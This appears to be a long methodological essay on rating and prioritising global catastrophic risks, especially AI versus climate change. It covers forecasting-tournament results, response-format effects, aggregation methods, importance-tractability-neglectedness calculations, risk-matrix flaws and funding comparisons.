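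The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, where the gap for extinction is 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war. But the experts' probability of extinction is seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. A funder who multiplies probability by harm should care more about this ratio.

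The two groups agreed on non-human causes, so the experts did not simply give higher figures for everything. Both groups could start from the record of past asteroid impacts.

None of this shows how AI compares with climate change. The XPT had no question about extinction or catastrophe from human-caused climate change, and its row for non-human causes can't substitute for one. Its climate questions covered topics such as global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind power, and the amount of carbon dioxide machines remove from the air. A climate row to compare with the XPT's AI row has to come from different people who answered a different question.

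Subtraction doesn't produce a climate figure either. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause, minus their figures for AI and nuclear war, leaves about 0.55%. Medians don't subtract exactly, though, and the remainder would also have to cover pandemics, for which the main tournament asked about catastrophe but not extinction. (Some of its funders worried that discussing extinction by pathogens might give people dangerous ideas.)

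The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes together at 1%, which raises doubt about Good Judgment's forecast of 1% for extinction with climate change as a necessary cause. Both figures could be right only if almost all of the extinction risk this century depended on climate change. It seems more likely that one of them is far wrong, which is a reason to be wary of any single group's estimate of probabilities this low.

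### Raters who are high on everything

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for biological risks and nuclear war. They may think that societies cope badly with shocks of any kind, or that AI will make the other dangers worse. Some may just be pessimists. Karger thought the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

Differences in raters' overall optimism distort a comparison between rows much less if each person rates every row. Suppose an optimist puts AI at 0.1% and climate change at 0.01%, while a pessimist puts them at 10% and 1%. They differ by a factor of a hundred on both rows, but they agree that AI is ten times as likely. If a table-maker collected only the AI rating from the optimist and only the climate change rating from the pessimist, the table would rank climate change above AI, contrary to both people's views.

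### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the tournament's main report, documents "minimal convergence of beliefs". Forecasts moved most clearly on extinction from AI, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

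Even that movement may not have come from persuasion. Karger pointed out that news about AI safety could have changed the experts' minds during those months. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left, and departures can shift a median without anyone changing their mind. If five experts say 10% and five say 2%, the median is 6%. When four of the people who said 10% leave, it drops to 2%. Karger did not think departures had distorted the final figures much, since the people who stayed had barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs either. Keeping each person's first and last answers would let readers check how much departures shifted the median.

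Some of the debates were poor. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and neither side got any further. In other discussions, one person pointed out a fact that the other had missed, and the other changed their forecast.

The format made careful discussion difficult. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous usernames. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give people more help finding exactly where they disagree. This might not be enough, since sceptical and worried forecasters moved hardly any closer in a later study by the institute, even with much longer discussions.

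Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They think people look harder for evidence supporting their existing views when events are less likely to prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

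The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe and every kind of extinction. This could mean that better forecasters are less worried, but someone who is worried about AI and wrongly assumes that others agree will score badly on this test even if the worry is justified.

Sharing reasons has some value even when people end up far apart, because it helps them catch plain mistakes and leaves a written record of why each person chose a number. But a table-maker should not expect it to produce agreement, and should plan from the start for a wide spread of ratings.

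### Percentages or "1 in N"

The institute also asked 912 American college graduates the main questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby becomes president of the United States. The institute then asked them to fill in the number in "1 in N".

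| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in N", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second set of answers is almost six orders of magnitude lower, which moves the figure for all causes from band 1 to band 7 on the order-of-magnitude scale. Only the way of asking changed between the two surveys; no new argument about AI, war or disease had come up.

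The cause of the drop is unclear because the institute changed two things at once. The new format may have mattered, since people usually see odds such as "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries and percentages when they read about elections. The examples may also have lowered the answers. When the institute removed the most unlikely examples in a later test, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" rather than any particular number.

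A cleaner experiment would use four groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in N". In each pair, one group would see very unlikely examples and the other only ordinary ones. The format would be responsible if the two "1 in N" groups gave similar answers, and the examples would be responsible if the two groups that saw unlikely examples did.

Either set of answers could be wrong. People who normally deal with percentages may have trouble going below 1%, which would make the first set too high. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to sound optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put it at about 15%. But people shown a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million may assume that a sensible answer is about that low.

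Examples of known risks can help people estimate another risk when there is a true answer to check against. Karger asked Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the chance of dying from lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question about a kind of death that statisticians count every year, and lightning deaths are a much worse guide to the chance of extinction from AI.

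By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee expected a smaller effect in these groups, because experts mostly have settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the estimates enormously. If the public's figures had fallen by a factor of only 600, the 2% for AI would have become about 1 in 30,000.

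Until someone runs that test, the safest course is to use the same format for every row and write each option both ways, as in "0.1% (1 in 1,000)". The examples should cover the whole range, from a coin toss to the presidency. If AI estimates were collected in percentages and climate estimates as "1 in N", the AI estimates could be much higher purely because of the wording.

### How the first forecasts turned out

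By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the predictions people made in 2022. It counts 172 questions, whereas other accounts count 59, presumably because many questions asked about several dates.

Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU covers school and university subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

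| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached its actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI reached its actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

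Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

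The median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, which would place it ahead of roughly five-sixths of the participants. But taking the median cancels out only the mistakes that differ from person to person. Nearly everybody underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the median forecast was too low as well.

The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and views about long-run risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. A good forecast of the hydrogen price is therefore no reason to put more trust in that person's figure for extinction. The lack of a link also makes it harder to correct the long-run forecasts. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this is a weak reason to raise their 0.38%, because participants who were worried about AI and those who were not made mostly similar forecasts for the near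 future and disagreed about what would happen after that.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the institute's later LEAP survey is a better guide to what AI experts think now.

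### Three ways to combine five ratings

Suppose five people rate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. A table-maker can combine these ratings into one number in at least three reasonable ways.

The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 7.2%. The median is the middle value, 1%. The third method, the geometric mean of odds, takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5% chance has odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. The method multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

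O = p / (1 − p)

G = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃ × O₄ × O₅)^(1/5)

combined probability = G / (1 + G)

Here G is about 0.0074, which gives 0.74%. The mean is nearly ten times as high, although all three numbers summarise the same five opinions. The next table shows what happens to each number when one rater changes their answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
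| Highest rating goes from 30% to 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Middle rating goes from 1% to 3% | 7.6% | 3% | 0.92% |
| Lowest rating goes from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.30% |
| Lowest rating goes from 0.01% to zero | 7.2% | 1% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest rating. In the original example, the 30% rating accounts for 83% of the mean. Using the mean is defensible if the table-maker thinks one of the five people has the right probability but has no idea which. Each rating then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability of a catastrophe is the mean of the five. The mean suits a funder who is calculating expected benefits and doesn't want to ignore a serious minority view. It is a poor choice if the highest rating may come from someone who misread the question.

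The median is the best protection against careless or eccentric answers, and the XPT's short-range results give some evidence for it. It works well as the headline figure for a large group whose skill and effort vary. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are, so it would still be 1% if the two people above it had both said 90%. With only five raters, it can also jump when one person changes their mind, as the third row shows.

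The geometric mean of odds is most reasonable when the raters are all well informed and tend to be wrong by some multiple, such as ten times too high or too low. If the true chance is 1%, and one person says 10% while another says 0.1%, this method gives 1.04%, whereas the arithmetic mean gives about 5%. However, one tiny estimate can greatly lower the result. A rater who switches from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million may have no evidence for the change, but the combined figure drops by more than half. A single zero makes the whole result zero. In the XPT, seven of 163 participants put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, so using this method on their answers means leaving those people out or replacing their zeros with some small number.

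Using odds rather than probabilities ensures that the combined chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe always add up to 100%. The plain geometric mean of the five probabilities is 0.68%, and the geometric mean of the corresponding chances of no catastrophe (99.99%, 99.9%, 99%, 95% and 70%) is about 92%, so the two add up to only about 93%.

Gaps of this size also occur in real surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When the XPT's forecasts of extinction from AI are converted to yearly risks and the zeros are removed, the mean is about nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean.

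The choice can also decide which row comes first. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the same five people also rate climate change, and they disagree about it much less.

| | Ratings, in the same order of raters | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| Climate change | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 1.7% | 2% | 1.4% |

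AI is about four times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe if the ratings are combined using the mean, but about half as likely under either of the other methods. Three of the five raters rated climate change higher, but the other two rated AI much higher than anyone rated climate change. A table-maker who chose the method after seeing the ratings could decide which risk ranks higher, so it is important to choose the method beforehand and use it for every row.

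### Showing the spread

A single combined figure would hide how much the XPT's forecasters disagreed. Among the superforecasters who gave AI a nonzero chance of causing extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' estimates varied less, but even without two much lower answers, they ranged from around 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

For the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the bottom. A similar group of superforecasters would therefore probably produce a similar median. But a narrow interval around the median doesn't show that the superforecasters agreed with one another, and it is even weaker evidence that they were close to the truth.

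A useful cell would therefore give the number of raters, the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers, the lowest and highest answers, and the number of zeros. If the raters come from distinct groups, each group should have its own line. For the five invented AI ratings, the cell could read "five raters, median 1%, middle half 0.1% to 5%, full range 0.01% to 30%".

Separate lines also make it harder to average the groups' figures without thinking. Karger advised against assuming that the truth lies between the two, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Making the decision twice, once with each group's figure, is more useful because it shows whether the answer changes. Matt Clancy found that it can when he weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of biological catastrophes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*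 (2023). His results depend heavily on which group's forecasts go into the calculation.

The same can happen with a grant. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and a funder would pay for any reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points. The funder would support the programme using the experts' median of 3%, which implies a reduction of 0.3 points, but not using the superforecasters' 0.38%, which implies 0.038 points. The average of the two medians, 1.7%, implies 0.17 points and would also favour the grant, but a funder who saw only that average would not know that the decision depended on which group to believe.

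## Rating tractability and turning ratings into priorities

The grant in that example would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and that fraction matters as much as the probability does. If the programme removed only a hundredth, the funder would reject it even on the experts' figures, because a hundredth of 3% is 0.03 percentage points. Forecasters have argued over the probabilities for years, but they have done much less work on how much funding can reduce them.

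### The three factors

Funders often combine a risk's size with what they can do about it by using the importance–tractability–neglectedness formula. Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours later gave it units, which it explains in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
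- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When a funder multiplies the three factors, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a danger carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, so solving 1% of the problem removes 0.02 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and that the field spends $50 million a year, so an extra $1 million is a 2% increase. Each extra $1 million then reduces the risk by 0.02 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.004 percentage points.

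All three factors must refer to the same problem. A rater who combines the importance of climate change as a whole with the money spent on geoengineering alone will get a very high but meaningless rating. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to rate higher than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and someone could raise the ranking of a favourite cause by defining it narrowly.

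### What another dollar buys

Tractability is easier to judge as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Let p be the risk, R the yearly spending on it, and t the fraction of the risk that each doubling removes. If spending rises from R to R + x, the number of doublings is log₂(1 + x/R), so the risk removed is:

p × t × log₂(1 + x/R) = p × t × ln(1 + x/R) / ln 2

When x is small compared with R, ln(1 + x/R) is almost exactly x/R. The gain per extra dollar is therefore:

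p × t / (R ln 2)

Suppose AI and climate change each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each doubling of spending removes a tenth of that risk. The world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and $100 billion on climate change. An extra $1 million then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.4 in a million if spent on AI, and by a hundredth as much, 0.014 in a million, if spent on climate change. Doubling spending in either field would lower its risk by 0.1 percentage points, but this would cost an extra $1 billion for AI and $100 billion for climate change.

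Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point. He considered problems of unknown difficulty, such as finding a vaccine, and assumed that each doubling of total spending was equally likely to be the one that solved the problem, up to some limit. The chance per doubling is then the chance of success by that limit, divided by the number of doublings it takes to get there:

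| Chance of success by the limit | Limit, compared with spending so far | Doublings | Chance per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 6.6 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 10,000 times | 13.3 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 100 times | 6.6 | 0.75% |

If a rater misjudges how much work a problem needs by a factor of 100, their tractability estimate is off by only a factor of two. Misjudging whether the problem can be solved at all causes a much larger error. Cotton-Barratt concluded that for problems that plausibly can be solved, tractability may matter less than the other two factors. He applied the method to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and the odds in the top row, and got a return of about $22 per dollar.

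He used total spending to date in one version of the model and annual spending in another. The choice makes a large difference when fields grow at different rates. If climate spending had always grown by 5% a year, the total so far would be 21 times this year's figure, while for a field whose spending doubled every year it would be only twice. If climate spending this year were 100 times the other field's, its total to date would be about 1,000 times as large.

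### What would reverse the result

Climate change comes out ahead in the example if its p × t is more than 100 times that of AI, or if the donor can find a part of the climate problem that few people fund. These are some invented cases, with the gain from an extra $1 million in millionths of a catastrophe:

| Case | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| A doubling removes only 0.05% of the AI risk | 0.007 | 0.014 |
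| Climate risk is 5% and a doubling removes half of it; a doubling removes 1% of the AI risk | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| The climate money goes to a niche that receives $10 million a year, where a doubling removes 1% of the climate risk | 1.4 | 14 |

The last case is probably the most realistic, and it resembles the argument for putting geoengineering above the rest of climate change in 2015.

The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The formula gives a hundredfold difference because it assumes logarithmic returns, under which t is the same in a large field as in a small one. According to the forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default but used a gentler curve for GiveWell's grants, with the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to R^0.375. On that curve, a hundred times the spending makes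 an extra dollar only 5.6 times less valuable. If climate work followed it, a modest lead in p for climate would nearly eliminate AI's advantage in the example.

### Why tractability is the hardest column

A rater can look up how much a field spends but has to predict what more spending would achieve, which is why 80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest factor to score. For global catastrophes, raters also get almost no feedback on their predictions. If a programme halves a risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe rises from about 95% to 98%, so 50 years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the programme worked.

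Raters rely on intermediate measures of progress. Climate change has a good one, since anyone can check whether emissions fell. AI safety has no measure as clear, because an AI system that passes a safety test may still be unsafe in real use.

A lack of progress is also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. If ten years of alignment research had produced no solution, one rater could reasonably lower t and another could reasonably want to fund new approaches.

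There is some evidence for logarithmic returns in research. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources spent on them grew exponentially, as the rule predicts. He expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts early in a field's life and lower near the end. One study he cites found that new fields followed a square-root curve, where an extra dollar is a tenth as valuable once spending has grown a hundredfold.

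Some projects don't follow the rule at all. Half a railway bridge is useless, so the money that finishes it is worth far more than the money that starts it. In early 2020, raising spending on a Covid-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved very little, because nobody could have supplied billions of people for that sum. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have achieved a lot. A very new field may also have no organisations able to use a grant.

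The work could also do harm. Safety research might help companies build more powerful AI sooner, and research on reflecting sunlight might encourage one country to try it alone. A single figure for t doesn't show this risk, because a project that will certainly remove 1% of a risk gets the same figure as one with a 55% chance of removing 10% and a 45% chance of adding 10%.

### Published estimates

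Laura Duffy modelled possible backfires in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023). Duffy invented twelve scenarios for what a $100 million project on existential risk might achieve over the next 120 to 180 years, and judged how plausible each one was. The results are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per $1 billion. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

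| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is good | Risk removed if good | Expected result | Duffy's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | Extremely plausible |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | Plausible |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | Possible |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | Possible |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | Implausible |

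Scenarios 7 and 8 differ only in the chance of a backfire, and the higher chance halves the expected result. Even scenario 8 may overstate the expected result, because Duffy assumed that a backfire would never do more harm than a success would do good. With success at 55% and backfire at 45%, the expected result would fall to zero if a typical backfire were about 1.2 times as large as a typical success. Duffy also considered donors who especially dislike the risk of their own money doing nothing or making things worse. Even a slight aversion of this kind made every scenario with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than not spending the money.

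These results give rough values of t. If a field spends $1 billion a year on a 1% risk, then 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion means that doubling that spending removes about 0.2% to 7% of the risk. If the risk is 10%, doubling removes only 0.02% to 0.7% of it. The worked example's value of 10% for t is therefore optimistic. These ranges are based on Duffy's judgement of what researchers consider plausible, not on measurements.

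A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists argued that tractability varies less than people think. The contributor started with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and humanity could probably do better than that on most problems it knows how to work on. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. The scoring guide from 80,000 Hours runs from 0.01% to 100% per doubling, a factor of 10,000.

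If this is right, anyone who accepts that one risk is 300 times as large as another, and equally neglected, can't offset the difference by calling the smaller one more tractable. But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, and there are exceptions for problems that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to approach. Some people would put AI alignment in the second group. One critic thought that attempts to steer human culture over the very long term could differ in tractability by at least six orders of magnitude, and that health programmes look similar only because people compare those that already have good evidence. Another reader suggested that people define problems so that they look mostly unsolved but still possible to dent, which would make their tractability look similar even if it isn't.

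The factor of 100 seems a reasonable default for two established fields with active research programmes. It is much less reliable for a single grant, which could easily achieve nothing.

### What 272 experts expected mitigation to do

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much experts think precautions could reduce the risks from AI. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

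Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigation, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
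| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe harm to things like democracy or privacy. This threshold is low. The usual one is the death of 10% of humanity, which is about 800 times as many people, and Hurricane Katrina would have met the lower threshold on cost alone. These percentages therefore can't go into a table beside Ord's or the XPT's. They can't be added up either, because the risks overlap.

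The last column gives the fall in each risk but not the cost of achieving it, so it is not an estimate of tractability. The fall for misalignment would imply that each doubling of spending removes about 27% of the remaining risk if pragmatic mitigation meant two doublings, but about 12% if it meant five. The experts may also have had regulation in mind, which costs a donor little to argue for and may never pass. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask the experts which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. They add that the higher risks may have fallen further simply because they had further to fall.

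The study gives some reason to think these risks can be reduced, since the experts expected ordinary precautions to cut several of them roughly in half. The same precautions might not halve the chance of human extinction.

### Why grades cannot simply be multiplied

Many tables contain grades such as "medium-high" where the formula needs numbers. Converting the grades to scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them is unreliable because, as Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, grades give only an order. A risk graded 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one graded 2.

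In this invented example, each step on either scale is a factor of ten:

| | Likelihood | Deaths | Grades multiplied | Grades added | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.001% (grade 1) | 1 billion (grade 5) | 5 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Risk B | 0.01% (grade 2) | 10 million (grade 3) | 6 | 5 | 1,000 |

Multiplying the grades puts B first, although A has ten times the expected deaths. This kind of mistake mostly gives too low a rank to risks that are very unlikely and very severe, as many of the risks in a table of global catastrophes are.

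Adding the grades gives the right order here because each grade is in effect a logarithm, and log(AB) = log A + log B. 80,000 Hours uses this in its scoring system, where two extra points on any factor mean ten times the impact. The order-of-magnitude bands for likelihood work the same way, as long as the other columns also use powers of ten. Rounding errors still multiply, so if each of three columns could be off by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 27.

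A risk matrix replaces the arithmetic with a grid of likelihood against severity, with a priority level in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the second leak higher because each spill is bigger.

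Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the likelier risks are less severe. Take a two-by-two grid in which likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is "high". A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is high on one scale, so it gets medium priority. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so it gets low priority. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.035 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second, so the second is four times as large. If every risk's two ratings added up to 0.75, as in this example, the matrix would be wrong every time it ranked a medium risk above a low one, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

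Cox proposed minimum conditions for a sensible matrix, including that everything in the top category should be a bigger risk than anything in the bottom one. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that, under these conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood row must have the lowest priority, however severe the outcome, because that row includes events with almost no chance of happening. This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes. On a scale whose bottom band covers everything below 0.2%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction would have to get the same priority as a 1 in a billion chance of a minor accident.

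Matrices remain common in official hazard warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes fixing them by starting with probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity. That suits storms, for which forecasters have plenty of past cases. Cox also raised a further problem for funders, which is that the categories can't show where to spend money, since a "high" risk that no grant could reduce should get nothing.

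### Why 80,000 Hours demoted climate change

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change off its list of the most pressing problems and into a second group, alongside global health. It explained the decision factor by factor in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*.

Neglectedness was the clearest reason to give climate change a lower priority. Annual climate finance had nearly doubled from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion, roughly ten times the world's spending on biosecurity. On scale, the charity noted that projected warming by 2100 under current policies was about 2.7°C, down from the 3.9°C projected in 2014. It also thought climate change was much less likely to cause human extinction than AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

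Tractability favoured climate change. Emissions provide a clear measure of success, and several policies have visibly worked. German subsidies in the 2000s helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, and emissions per person in Britain have fallen by a third since 2007. The charity thought this advantage was too small to make up for the other two factors.

On the charity's own figures, it is hard to argue that tractability changes the ranking. The charity thinks the risk from AI could plausibly be 1% or more, at least a hundred times its estimate of 1 in 10,000 for climate change's indirect contribution. If climate change also receives over a thousand times as much money, it would have to be more than 100,000 times as tractable as AI risk to rank equally. A stronger objection to the ranking would challenge the risk estimates or the way the charity counted the money.

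One of 80,000 Hours' reasons was that it expected progress on climate change to continue, but that reason has since weakened because UNEP's latest projections have risen slightly. The charity did not tell people to leave climate work, and it still wanted the world to spend more on the problem. Its advice was for people starting their careers, who have an extra reason to choose another problem. Johannes Ackva, a climate grantmaker, had told the charity that policies and technologies might largely settle the path of emissions within 10 to 15 years, before many of those people reached their most productive years.

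### Spending now and in 2015

Climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024 and reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026). Growth has slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2–3%.

AI safety receives far less, but its funding has grown much faster. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, which models how much money could reach the field, starts from $410 million a year. Two large funders together account for about that much. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025, and Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million. The bulletin's publisher, Manifund, cautions that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

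Berger's impression in 2014 was that philanthropic funding for AI safety was in the single-digit millions of dollars at most. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone should pass $1 billion in 2026, so this funding has grown more than a hundredfold. If p and t had stayed the same, an extra dollar would now remove less than a hundredth as much risk as it did then. Climate finance has more than tripled since 2019/20 and was already rising before that. If it has quadrupled since 2015, AI's advantage from neglectedness has shrunk by a factor of at least 25. Higher estimates of the risk from AI and growth in the number of people able to do useful work with the money could offset some of this.

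AI is still much the more neglected of the two on these totals, but the totals measure different things. Climate finance includes solar farms that investors build for profit. The AI figure covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out safety teams at companies and government institutes. A donor might reasonably count only the climate money aimed at preventing the worst outcomes, though nobody has a good figure for that. The table below uses $10 billion as an invented example, and $1 billion for AI. It gives the number of times as tractable as AI that climate change would have to be for an extra dollar to remove the same amount of risk:

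| Risk estimates | All $2.1 trillion counts | Only $10 billion counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: AI 10%, climate 0.1% | 210,000 | 1,000 |
| Superforecasters: AI 0.38% (XPT), climate 1% (Good Judgment) | about 800 | about 4 |

If tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100, climate change can match AI as a priority only in the bottom right cell. For that cell to apply, a donor has to accept the superforecasters' figures and exclude more than 99% of climate finance. The choice of which money to count changes the result by a factor of 210, more than any plausible disagreement about t would.

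Expected future funding also affects priorities. *AI safety philanthropic capital* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that donors could soon spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would have $3.7 billion a year. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar today brings the eventual solution forward by an amount that depends on how much the field is spending when the solution arrives. An extra $1 billion would bring it forward by a year if the field were then spending $1 billion a year, but by only about 14 weeks if it were spending $3.7 billion. A donor who expects that much money to arrive should probably favour work that has to happen early, such as training researchers, over work that later donors could fund just as well.

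## Finding out why raters disagree

Two donors can give a risk very different ratings and still agree that it deserves more money, or give it the same rating and fund different things. Before they argue about who is right, they need to know what they disagree about. Most disputes over climate and AI ratings have at least one of five sources:

| Source | Typical exchange | Question that exposes it |
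|---|---|---|
| Different events | One rater says humans could lose control to AI for good. The other replies that some people would survive. | What would have to happen, and by when, for you to say the catastrophe had occurred? |
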